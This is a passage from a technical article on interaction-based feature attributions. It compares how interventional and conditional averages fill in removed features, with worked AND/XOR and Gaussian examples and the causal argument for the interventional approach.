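# Interventional and conditional averages in interaction-based feature attributions

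## Removing features and measuring interactions

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, called features. A credit model might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default; an attribution gives each of the three a share of that probability. Interaction-based attributions add separate terms for pairs and larger groups of features, because two features together can affect the output in a way that neither does alone. Many attribution methods compare the model's output with a feature present to its output with the feature removed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 such methods.

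Removing a feature is difficult because most prediction functions need a value for every feature they were trained on, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) point out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. A credit model, for example, usually has no setting for "income unknown". The field's best-known formulas come from cooperative game theory, where a game already includes a score for every group of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) stress in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a model is not a game by default. To use the formulas, one must first build a game from the model, which means deciding which values replace the missing ones.

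### Three rules for filling the gap

Let $f$ be a model with a set $D$ of $d$ features, and let $x$ be the input whose output we want to explain. Let $S \subseteq D$ be a set of features to keep, and $-S$ the rest. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and those in $-S$ take replacement values.

The simplest filling is a single baseline, one fixed input $b$ whose values replace the removed ones:

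$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{-S}).$$

This takes one model call per set. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices for $b$, including the all-zeros vector, the population mean and a blurred copy of an image. The choice can be very arbitrary. Chen and colleagues use the all-zeros baseline to explain the output for a man of a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. Gender receives an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1.

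The interventional average replaces the fixed point with a reference distribution, the distribution from which the removed features draw their values. It uses their joint marginal distribution, regardless of the kept values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right].$$

Here $X$ is a random input from the data. In practice the expectation is a mean over a background sample. Each row supplies all the missing values at once, so the removed features keep their correlations with one another but lose those with the kept features. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish this rule from the "product of marginals", which draws every removed feature independently.

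The conditional average respects that link:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

When we keep an applicant's very high income and remove their debt, the interventional average fills in debts from all applicants, while the conditional average fills in debts only from applicants with that income. The two averages can differ only when some features are kept and others are removed. Both equal the mean output over the data when every feature is removed, and $f(x)$ when every feature is kept.

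An interventional average is a mean of single-baseline games, one for each background row. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves this for Shapley values, and Herren and colleagues reach the same result through regression. The conditional average can't in general be split this way, because the rows that can supply values for the removed features change with $S$. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the field's most popular method. They first defined the game with the conditional average, then suggested the interventional one because conditional expectations are hard to compute.

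### Möbius coefficients and the Shapley value

A value function for $d$ features holds $2^d$ numbers, over a million when $d$ is 20. The Möbius coefficients reorganise them by taking out of each $v(S)$ everything that smaller sets already account for:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For the empty set this is the constant $v(\emptyset)$. For one feature it is the main effect, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and for a pair it is

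$$m(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The pair's coefficient is the gain from keeping both features minus the gains from keeping each alone. It is positive when the two features add more together than they do separately, and negative when they add less. The order of a term is the number of features in $S$. Adding the coefficients recovers the game, $v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T)$, and no other assignment of numbers to sets does so, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) recall in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. Game theorists call $m(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend.

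The Shapley value compresses all this into one number per feature. It is a weighted average of what feature $i$ adds to each set that lacks it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

The weights are those of a random order of arrival: $\phi_i$ is the average gain when $i$ joins whichever features happen to have come before it. Written in Möbius coefficients, the formula becomes much shorter:

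$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each coefficient $m(S)$ equally among the features in $S$. Gevaert and Saeys (2022) give a compact proof in *PDD-SHAP*. They write the game as a sum of simpler games, one for each set $S$, that equal $m(S)$ when all of $S$ is present and zero otherwise. A feature outside $S$ never changes the value of that game, so its share is zero. The features in $S$ are interchangeable and their shares must add up to $m(S)$, so each gets $m(S)/|S|$. Since the Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, a feature's total is the sum of $m(S)/|S|$ over every $S$ that contains it. The proof holds however the removed features are given their values. For three features, Herren and colleagues get $\phi_1 = m(1) + \tfrac12[m(12) + m(13)] + \tfrac13 m(123)$, where $m(12)$ is short for $m(\{1,2\})$.

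A feature's Shapley value can thus differ in sign from its main effect. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The main effect of "but" was negative, as one might expect of the word in isolation. Its Shapley value was positive because the word interacted positively with "bad" and "enjoyable".

Gevaert and Saeys fitted regression trees to the low-order terms of the interventional average and computed Shapley values from those terms alone. On most of their five tabular datasets, terms of order one and two reproduced sampled Shapley values with an $R^2$ close to 0.9 or higher. They concluded that the models contained almost no interactions among more than two features. The results support this conclusion less well than they support the approximation, because each Shapley value includes only a third of a three-way term, so Shapley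 values can match closely even when the model has sizeable higher-order terms.

### The link to functional ANOVA

Statisticians had much the same decomposition long before SHAP. Functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance"), which goes back to Hoeffding in 1948, writes a function as a constant plus main effects plus interactions, with one term for each set of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} f_S(x_S).$$

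Each $f_S$ is the average of $f$ with the features in $S$ fixed, minus all lower-order terms. In the local game, $v(S)$ concerns the prediction at a single input $x$. By Corollary 1 of Fumagalli and colleagues, the Möbius coefficients of this game are the functional ANOVA terms evaluated at that input, $m(S) = f_S(x)$. They are equal because both definitions subtract the same lower-order terms from the same averages.

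Fumagalli and colleagues define a functional ANOVA for each of the three removal rules, so their corollary covers all three. Herren and colleagues use the name more strictly, writing that the decomposition into Harsanyi dividends always holds but that reading it as functional ANOVA assumes independent features. Earlier versions of their paper left this distinction unclear. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but independence also affects the decomposition's properties. With independent features, every term beyond the constant averages to zero, no two terms are correlated, and the variance of the output is the sum of the terms' variances. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) credits the theorem for this case to Hoeffding and Stone, and *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) starts from the same result. With dependent features, the coefficients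 still add up to $f(x)$, but the variance no longer divides this way.

### An example with independent features

Let $f$ be the logical AND of two bits: it returns 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and otherwise 0. The bits are independent and fair, and the input is $(1,1)$. With both bits removed, the average output is 0.25. Keeping $x_1 = 1$ raises it to 0.5, because the other bit is 1 half the time, and keeping only $x_2$ does the same. With both kept, the output is 1. The coefficients are then

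- constant: $0.25$;
- each main effect: $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$;
- interaction: $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25$.

Each bit has a Shapley value of $0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375$, and the two values sum to 0.75, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 0.25. The interventional and conditional averages are equal because the bits are independent. The main effects are $\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac14$, and the interaction is $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$. Each of these three terms takes the values $\pm\tfrac14$ with equal probability and so has variance $\tfrac1{16}$. The three variances sum to $\tfrac3{16}$, the variance of the AND.

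The same numbers look different when the interventional average is split into its four equally likely baselines:

| Baseline | Constant | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gate is all interaction relative to $(0,0)$ but a pure main effect of $x_2$ relative to $(1,0)$, where the first bit is already 1. Interactions of 1 and 0.25 are both correct for this gate at this input, because they are measured relative to different references.

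### When the three rules coincide

Theorem 2 of Fumagalli and colleagues gives general conditions under which two or all three of the rules agree. For a linear model, the interventional average equals the single-baseline value with $b = \mathbb{E}[X]$, even if the features are correlated. If the features are independent, the conditional average equals the interventional average for any model. If the model is also multilinear, all three rules agree when $b = \mathbb{E}[X]$. A multilinear model is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, so it can include products such as $x_1x_2$ but not squares.

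The AND gate written as $x_1x_2$ meets the last condition, with $b = (0.5, 0.5)$. But this agreement depends on the formula used for the gate. On bits, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ computes the same function, but at the baseline $(0.5, 0.5)$ it returns 0.5 and stays there when either input alone is raised to 1. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the interaction is 0.5. No data could settle which formula is right, because a bit never equals 0.5. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to the mean baseline in their gender example, where the mean person is half female and half male. The two averages avoid the problem here because they evaluate the gate only on actual bits.

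Theorem 2 gives sufficient conditions for the interventional and conditional averages to agree. Independence is necessary if they must agree for every model $f$. To see this, take any event among the removed features and let $f$ equal 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise. If the two averages agree for every such $f$, the kept values never change the probability of any such event, so the removed features are independent of the kept ones. A particular model can satisfy the agreement without independence. For example, a constant model has the same $v$ under every rule, however correlated its inputs. Sarpong and Commey's claim that interventional and conditional values agree only when the features are mutually independent, and otherwise give different Shapley values, is therefore too strong for individual models. When features are correlated, agreement depends on the model, and the two averages can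 differ even for a linear one.

### The reference distribution and the coalition weighting

A Shapley value involves two distributions that are easy to confuse. The reference distribution is over feature values and determines $v(S)$. The coalition weighting is over sets of kept features and determines how much each set counts after every $v(S)$ has been computed. Covert and colleagues treat three choices as independent: how to remove features, how to summarise their influence, and which model behaviour to study, such as a prediction or a loss. For example, the permutation test and the conditional permutation test in their catalogue both measure loss over a dataset and remove one feature at a time, so they differ only in the reference distribution.

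The Banzhaf value, a later rival of the Shapley value in game theory, shows the opposite change. It gives equal weight to every set that lacks feature $i$. In Möbius terms, each member of $S$ then receives $2^{1-|S|}\,m(S)$ in place of $m(S)/|S|$, as *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) sets out. For pairs the two fractions are both a half, so the two-bit AND cannot tell them apart. A three-bit AND at $(1,1,1)$ can. Under independent fair bits all eight of its coefficients equal $\tfrac18$; under an all-zeros baseline the three-way term is 1 and the rest are 0. Each bit then receives:

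| Reference | Shapley weighting | Banzhaf weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All-zeros baseline | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Independent fair bits | 0.292 | 0.281 |

Moving down a column changes the game, and moving along a row changes only how the same game is averaged.

Software that estimates Shapley values by regression also uses coalition weights when it fits an additive approximation to the numbers $v(S)$. In the formula that Herren and colleagues reproduce, with four features, a set of one or three kept features has weight $\tfrac14$ and a set of two has weight $\tfrac18$. Neither these weights nor those in interaction indices of order two and above affect which values replace the removed features.

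Weights on feature sets are easiest to confuse with a distribution over inputs when the features are binary. If $x$ is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, keeping $S$ means giving the model an input with ones on $S$ and zeros elsewhere. Weighting all sets equally is then numerically the same as using a uniform distribution over inputs, which matters for Fourier expansions.

### Words with more than one meaning

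"Marginal" has two unrelated senses in this literature. In game theory, the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ is the difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, where "marginal" has the economist's sense of the extra from one more unit. A marginal distribution is the distribution of some variables without regard to the others. Marginal contributions exist under every removal rule, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses the term in a passage about the conditional average. Plot names can also confuse readers, because the partial dependence plot averages over the marginal distribution, while the "marginal plot" is its conditional counterpart, as Fumagalli and colleagues note.

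The conditional average is also called "observational" or "conditional expectation", depending on the paper. "Observational" is an awkward label because the interventional average also fills in removed features with values from observed rows. "Interventional" usually refers to intervening on the model's inputs, but Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" because readers may think of interventions in the world. Their caution is justified, since other papers use "interventional" in a causal sense. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), an "interventional baseline" follows the causal structure among the features, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats the marginal version as a special case of a broader causal one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* calls the marginal version an "interventional conditional expectation", which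 combines the two terms.

"Baseline" is used even less consistently. In *InstaSHAP* (2025) it means a fixed reference value, as in the formula above. Herren and colleagues also use it for a whole reference distribution, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* uses it for three different sampling rules, and Fumagalli and colleagues use it for both the point $b$ and the constant term of the decomposition. The formula for $v(S)$ shows what a paper computes more reliably than any of these names.

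## The same model under different averages

Two bits are enough to show how correlation separates the interventional average from the conditional one. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each equal 1 half the time, and let $r$ be their correlation. The four possible inputs then have probabilities

$$P(1,1)=P(0,0)=\frac{1+r}{4},\qquad P(1,0)=P(0,1)=\frac{1-r}{4}.$$

The bits are independent at $r=0$ and always equal at $r=1$. The examples below use $r=0.8, where the bits match 90% of the time. The inputs $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ each make up 45% of the data, and the two mixed inputs make up 5% each.

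The input to explain is again $(1,1)$. If we keep $x_1=1$ and remove $x_2$, the interventional average fills in a 1 half the time, because half of all rows have $x_2=1$. The conditional average uses only rows with $x_1=1$ and fills in a 1 nine times out of ten. With two features, the choice of average can change only $v(1)$ and $v(2)$, the values with one feature kept. The table gives every value for three models and the resulting Möbius coefficients. The constant term is $v(\emptyset)$. XOR returns 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

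| Model | Average | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | $m(1)$ | $m(2)$ | $m(12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| AND | Interventional | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| AND | Conditional | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| XOR | Interventional | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
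| XOR | Conditional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

### A feature the model ignores

The first model returns $x_1$ and doesn't use $x_2$. Accordingly, the only nonzero interventional coefficient is a main effect of 0.5 for $x_1$. Under the conditional average, fixing $x_2=1$ makes it likely that $x_1$ is also 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and $x_2$ gets a main effect of 0.4. Once $x_1$ is also present, $x_2$ adds nothing, so a pairwise interaction of $-0.4$ cancels that main effect, even though the model uses only one feature.

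The conditional main effect of $x_2$ is $r(x_2-\tfrac12)$ and the interaction is $-r(x_2-\tfrac12)$. They cancel at every input, and the interaction doesn't depend on $x_1$. At $(0,0)$ the signs reverse, with a main effect of −0.4 and an interaction of +0.4. In this model the interaction has the opposite sign to the main effect it corrects, so overlap between features doesn't always produce a negative coefficient.

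Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the extreme case $r=1$, where the conditional coefficients at $(1,1)$ are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and the Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0.25. Janzing and colleagues explain that $x_2$ gets a nonzero value, even though the model does not depend on it, because $v$ in the conditional game changes when $x_2$ joins the empty set. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that Shapley values give zero to a player that never matters. They regard it as a flaw in the conditional average, which is part of the wider dispute covered in the next section.

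### AND: interactions of opposite sign

With independent bits, the constant, both main effects and the interaction of the AND gate were all 0.25. At $r=0.8$, under the interventional average, the constant and the interaction are 0.45 each, and the main effects are 0.05 each. These values are still a weighted mean of the four single-baseline games in the previous section, but $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ now have a weight of 0.45 each, and the two mixed baselines 0.05 each. With $(0,0)$ as the only baseline, the interaction is 1 at any correlation.

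Under the conditional average, knowing either bit alone raises the expected output by 0.45, from 0.45 to 0.9. Knowing both raises it by only 0.55, so the interaction is 0.55 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.35. The interaction has changed sign, although the model, the input and the data are the same as before.

For general $r$, the interventional interaction at $(1,1)$ is $(1+r)/4$ and the conditional one is $(1-3r)/4$. Both are 0.25 when $r=0$, and they move apart as $r$ grows, reaching +0.5 and −0.5 when the bits are identical. At $r=\tfrac13$ the conditional interaction is zero. The gate's output still depends on both bits, but at this input the overlap in their information offsets that dependence. At the same correlation, the conditional interaction is $+\tfrac13$ at $(0,0)$ and $-\tfrac13$ at $(1,0)$, so checking only $(1,1)$ would miss the interaction.

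### XOR: main effects from the interventional average

With XOR, the surprising terms come from the interventional average, not the conditional average as in the earlier examples. Neither bit alone helps predict whether the two bits differ, and the conditional average gives both main effects as zero, with a constant of 0.1 and an interaction of −0.1. The interventional average gives each bit a main effect of 0.4, balanced by an interaction of −0.9.

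These main effects come from the empty set. When both features are removed, the interventional average draws them together from a single row, which preserves their correlation, so they differ only 10% of the time. When we keep $x_1$ and draw $x_2$ from all rows, the correlation is lost and the features differ half the time. The jump from 0.1 to 0.5 measures this loss and doesn't depend on $x_1$ being 1, since keeping $x_1=0$ would produce the same jump.

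A small change to the reference distribution confirms this. If we draw every removed feature separately, as in the "product of marginals" rule, the empty set also has a value of 0.5. Both main effects are then zero and the interaction is −0.5, whatever the correlation. However, $v(\emptyset)$ no longer equals the model's average output on the data, which is 0.1.

The interventional main effect of each bit is thus a constant 0.4, and its average over the data is 0.4 rather than zero. Conditional main effects always average to zero, because averaging $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_1]$ over $X_1$ returns the overall mean. The formulas for general $r$ show which terms depend on the correlation:

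| Model | Average | Constant | $m(1)$ | $m(2)$ | $m(12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Interventional | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | Conditional | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac r2$ | $-\tfrac r2$ |
| AND | Interventional | $\tfrac{1+r}4$ | $\tfrac{1-r}4$ | $\tfrac{1-r}4$ | $\tfrac{1+r}4$ |
| AND | Conditional | $\tfrac{1+r}4$ | $\tfrac{1+r}4$ | $\tfrac{1+r}4$ | $\tfrac{1-3r}4$ |
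| XOR | Interventional | $\tfrac{1-r}2$ | $\tfrac r2$ | $\tfrac r2$ | $-\tfrac{1+r}2$ |
| XOR | Conditional | $\tfrac{1-r}2$ | 0 | 0 | $-\tfrac{1-r}2$ |

Only the first row does not depend on $r$. For AND and XOR, the interventional terms depend on the correlation too, so both the interventional and conditional averages describe the model together with the data.

### Why additive models have no interventional interactions

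The first row is an instance of a general result. A model is additive if it is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, $f(x)=c+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$. The functions $g_i$ can have any shape. Under the interventional average, each kept feature contributes its own value of $g_i$ and each removed feature contributes the mean:

$$v(S)=c+\sum_{i\in S}g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i\notin S}\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]
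=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\big(g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]\big).$$

Feature $i$ therefore adds the same amount to every set it is added to. The right-hand side is a constant plus one number per feature, and the Möbius coefficients are the only numbers whose sums over subsets give the game's values. So $m(\{i\})=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, and every coefficient of order two or more is zero. The proof uses only the marginal distribution of each feature, so the result holds even when features are correlated.

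For the conditional average, the mean of a removed feature becomes $\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)\mid X_S=x_S]$. This depends on which other features are in $S$, so the second equality fails. For example, when the model is $x_1$, the mean of the removed $x_1$ is 0.5 if nothing is kept and 0.9 if $x_2=1$ is kept.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend the result to models whose terms involve at most $n$ features each. Their Theorem 8 allows any dependence between features for the interventional average but assumes independence for the conditional average. Much as in the additive case, the interventional average of a term that uses only the features in a set $T$ depends only on which members of $T$ are kept. The term can therefore contribute to the coefficients of $T$ and its subsets, but not to the coefficient of any set with a feature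 outside $T$.

This limits how correlation can change an interventional explanation. Correlation can move part of a term down to smaller sets, as the main effects of XOR show, but it can't create an interaction of higher order than any in the model, or give an effect to an unused feature. Under the conditional average, it can do both. *InstaSHAP* reports that a model without conditional interactions is always additive, but that some additive models have conditional interactions once features are correlated. For two bits with $0<r<1$, the conditional interaction of $a x_1+b x_2$ is $-r\,[\,b(x_1-\tfrac12)+a(x_2-\tfrac12)\,]$, which is zero at all four inputs only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Since non-additive models always have conditional interactions, every non-constant model of these two bits has one at some input.

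Bordt and von Luxburg also trained an additive model on real data, the Folktables Travel dataset, and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software, which approximates interventional Shapley values. An additive model has no interactions to divide, so its exact interventional Shapley values should equal its main effects. For the one feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned, which suggests that the equality nearly holds even when the software approximates the values.

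Additivity can matter in practice when software groups features by their interactions. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) propose iSHAP in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*. The method divides the features into groups and gives each group one contribution. It searches for groups whose values add up closely to the prediction, with a penalty $\lambda$ for each pair of features in the same group. Xu and colleagues allow either average, and they prove in the supplement that the group values add up for an additive model. One step of the proof drops the kept features from the expectation of a function that doesn't use them. This step is valid under intervention or when the features are independent, and they assume independence in their proof for the conditional average.

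When the bits are correlated and the model is $x_1$, the assumption affects whether the features are grouped. After subtracting the mean output, the prediction is 0.5. The interventional values of the two separate features are 0.5 and 0, which add up exactly to the prediction, so any positive penalty keeps the features apart. The conditional values are 0.5 and 0.4. Their sum misses the prediction by 0.4, a squared error of 0.16, so joining the two features gives a better iSHAP objective whenever $\lambda<0.16$. The resulting group would present two overlapping features as an interaction, although the model has none.

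Main effects can differ between removal rules even when a model has no interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues use $2x_1+x_2^2+x_3^3$ as a test function, with standard normal features. It has no interactions under either a baseline of zero or the interventional average. At $x_2=1$, however, the squared term has a main effect of 1 relative to the baseline and 0 under the interventional average, because $x_2^2$ also averages 1 over the data.

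### Linear and product models with Gaussian features

Continuous features show the same behaviour, and for two Gaussian features Fumagalli and colleagues derive it in closed form. Let the features have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, and write $\bar x_i=x_i-\mu_i$. Let $s_i=\sigma_{12}/\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$, the slope of a regression of the other feature on feature $i$. For the linear model $f=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, with $j$ standing for the feature other than $i$:

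| Term | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $m(i)$ | $\beta_i\bar x_i$ | $(\beta_i+s_i\beta_j)\,\bar x_i$ |
| $m(12)$ | 0 | $-s_1\beta_2\bar x_1-s_2\beta_1\bar x_2$ |

Regressing the model's output on feature $i$ alone gives the conditional coefficient $\beta_i+s_i\beta_j$. It is the sum of feature $i$'s own effect, $\beta_i$, and the part of feature $j$'s effect that feature $i$ predicts, $s_i\beta_j$. The second term can be large enough to reverse the sign. If $f=x_1-2x_2$, with standardised features and a correlation of 0.8, then the main effect of $x_1$ at $x_1=1$ is $+1$ under the interventional average and $1-1.6=-0.6$ under the conditional one. Both signs are correct. Raising $x_1$ alone raises the output, but rows with high $x_1$ tend to have low outputs because their $x_2$ also tends to be high.

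The conditional interaction is the sum of one linear function of each feature, with no product of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it removes what the main effects counted twice. Bordt and von Luxburg give the simplest case, $f=x_1+x_2$ with standardised features and correlation $\rho$, where the main effects are $(1+\rho)x_1$ and $(1+\rho)x_2$ and the interaction is $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$. Readers who take "interaction" to mean that the effect of one feature depends on the other would misread this term.

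Adding a product term gives $f=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_{12}x_1x_2$. The interventional coefficients become

$$m(i)=(\beta_i+\beta_{12}\mu_j)\,\bar x_i-\beta_{12}\sigma_{12},\qquad
m(12)=\beta_{12}\,(\bar x_1\bar x_2+\sigma_{12}).$$

The covariance now appears in them as a fixed shift, which lowers each main effect and raises the interaction if $\beta_{12}\sigma_{12}$ is positive. This shift gave XOR its main effects. On bits, XOR is $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, so $\beta_{12}=-2$. The covariance at $r=0.8$ is 0.2, so $-\beta_{12}\sigma_{12}$ is 0.4, the value in the table.

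The conditional coefficients are

$$m(i)=(\beta_i+s_i\beta_j)\,\bar x_i+\beta_{12}\big[\bar x_i(\mu_j+s_ix_i)-\sigma_{12}\big],$$

$$m(12)=\beta_{12}(\bar x_1\bar x_2+\sigma_{12})-s_1\bar x_1(\beta_2+\beta_{12}x_1)-s_2\bar x_2(\beta_1+\beta_{12}x_2).$$

The first part of $m(12)$ is the interventional interaction. The other two parts subtract what each feature predicts about the contribution of the other. These two parts and the conditional main effects contain squares of $x_1$ and $x_2$, even though the model is linear in each feature when the other is fixed.

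The derivation uses the Gaussian assumption only to make the conditional mean of one feature linear in the other. A bit takes only two values, and a line can pass through any two points, so the formulas also hold exactly for the bits. For AND at $(1,1)$, with $\beta_{12}=1$, $\bar x_i=0.5$ and $s_i=0.8$, the conditional interaction is $0.25+0.2-0.4-0.4=-0.35$, as before.

### A noise feature among four correlated features

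Fumagalli and colleagues also ran an experiment with four standard normal features, all pairs having the same correlation $\rho$. The target was

$$F(x)=2x_1+2x_2+2x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so $x_4$ played no part in it. For each of $\rho=0$, 0.5 and 0.9 they drew 10,000 samples and fitted a linear model that had the right product terms as inputs. They then explained the input $(1,1,1,1)$ and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. The interventional average used 512 background rows. For the conditional average they used the true conditional distributions, which removes the usual difficulty of estimating them.

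At $\rho=0.9$ the conditional main effect of $x_4$ was about as high as those of the three features in the formula. The fitted models had an $R^2$ above 0.99 on new data, so the exact main effects of $F$ should be close to those of the models:

| $\rho$ | Interventional: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Interventional: $x_3$ | Interventional: $x_4$ | Conditional: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Conditional: $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
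| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.37 |

The effect of $x_4$ comes entirely from its correlation with the other three features. When $\rho=0.9$ and $x_4=1$, each of the others has an expected value of 0.9, and the linear terms alone contribute 5.4. A conditional main effect measures how much knowing one feature changes the expected prediction. At this correlation, each of the four changes it by almost the same amount, so the main effects count the same information four times. The constant and the main effects add up to about 26.8, but the prediction is 8, so the interactions must add up to about −18.8.

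The interventional average keeps $x_4$ at zero throughout, but it raises the main effect of $x_3$ from 2 to 2.9. Fumagalli and colleagues trace this increase to the covariance between $x_1$ and $x_2$. When only $x_3$ is kept, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ averages $\rho x_3$, which adds $\rho$ to the main effect at this input. The three-way product also adds $\rho$ to each of the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the term $x_1x_2$ subtracts the same amount here.

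The interventional pairwise terms change more. The function has no separate $x_1x_3$ term, and at $\rho=0$ the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is zero. At $\rho=0.9$ it is −1.8, which comes entirely from the three-way product. The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0.1, even though the function contains their product. A ranking of pairwise interactions could therefore place $x_1$ and $x_3$ well above $x_1$ and $x_2$.

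Fumagalli and colleagues also measured the full effect of each feature, which is the change in $v$ when that feature is added last. At $\rho=0.9$, the full effect of $x_1$ is 4 under the interventional average but only 0.14 under the conditional one, because the expected value of $x_1$ given the other three features is already 0.96. A feature can thus have a conditional effect of 6.5 when added first and almost none when added last. The full effect of $x_4$ is exactly zero under both averages, because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ determine the output.

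## The case for interventional and the case for conditional averages

In the experiment with four correlated features, the target did not depend on $x_4$, but $x_4$ still received a conditional main effect of 6.37. Researchers who favour the interventional average count this as an error. Those who favour the conditional average see it as information about the data, and object that the interventional average relies on inputs that would never occur. Most of the argument has been about Shapley values, but it applies at least as strongly to interactions, because a pairwise term combines several averages and has the faults of each.

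### Setting an input as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues take their argument for the interventional average from the theory of causality. Suppose a hidden common cause $Z$ influences $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and these three influence an outcome $Y$. Observing $X_1=x_1$ tells us something about $Z$, and so also changes what we expect of $X_2$ and $X_3$. The difference between $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1=x_1]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ therefore mixes the influence of $X_1$ with that of the other two. To isolate $X_1$, one has to set it from outside, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(X_1=x_1)$. This breaks the link between $X_1$ and $Z$, while $X_2$ and $X_3$ keep their usual joint distribution:

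$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3.$$

Next, Janzing and colleagues separate an object's true features from the inputs that someone enters into the model. The two normally match, but they don't have to. A bank clerk can overwrite the income field in an application without changing the applicant's real income or debts. Inside the program, no input affects another input, and together the inputs determine the output. If we set the inputs in $S$, the remaining inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, so

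$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{-S})].$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, not the real-world outcome it predicts. The right-hand side is the interventional average. The only causal fact the derivation needs is that the inputs cause the output, so it holds whether or not high incomes lead real applicants to borrow more.

The same reasoning gives the pairwise coefficient a causal meaning:

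$$m(12)=\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_1,x_2)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_2)]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y]\big).$$

The first bracket is the effect of setting input 1 when input 2 is already set, and the second is the effect of setting input 1 alone. The two effects are equal in an additive model, as the proof in the previous section implies, so the interaction is zero. An input that the program ignores has no effect in either case, so it gets no term of any order.

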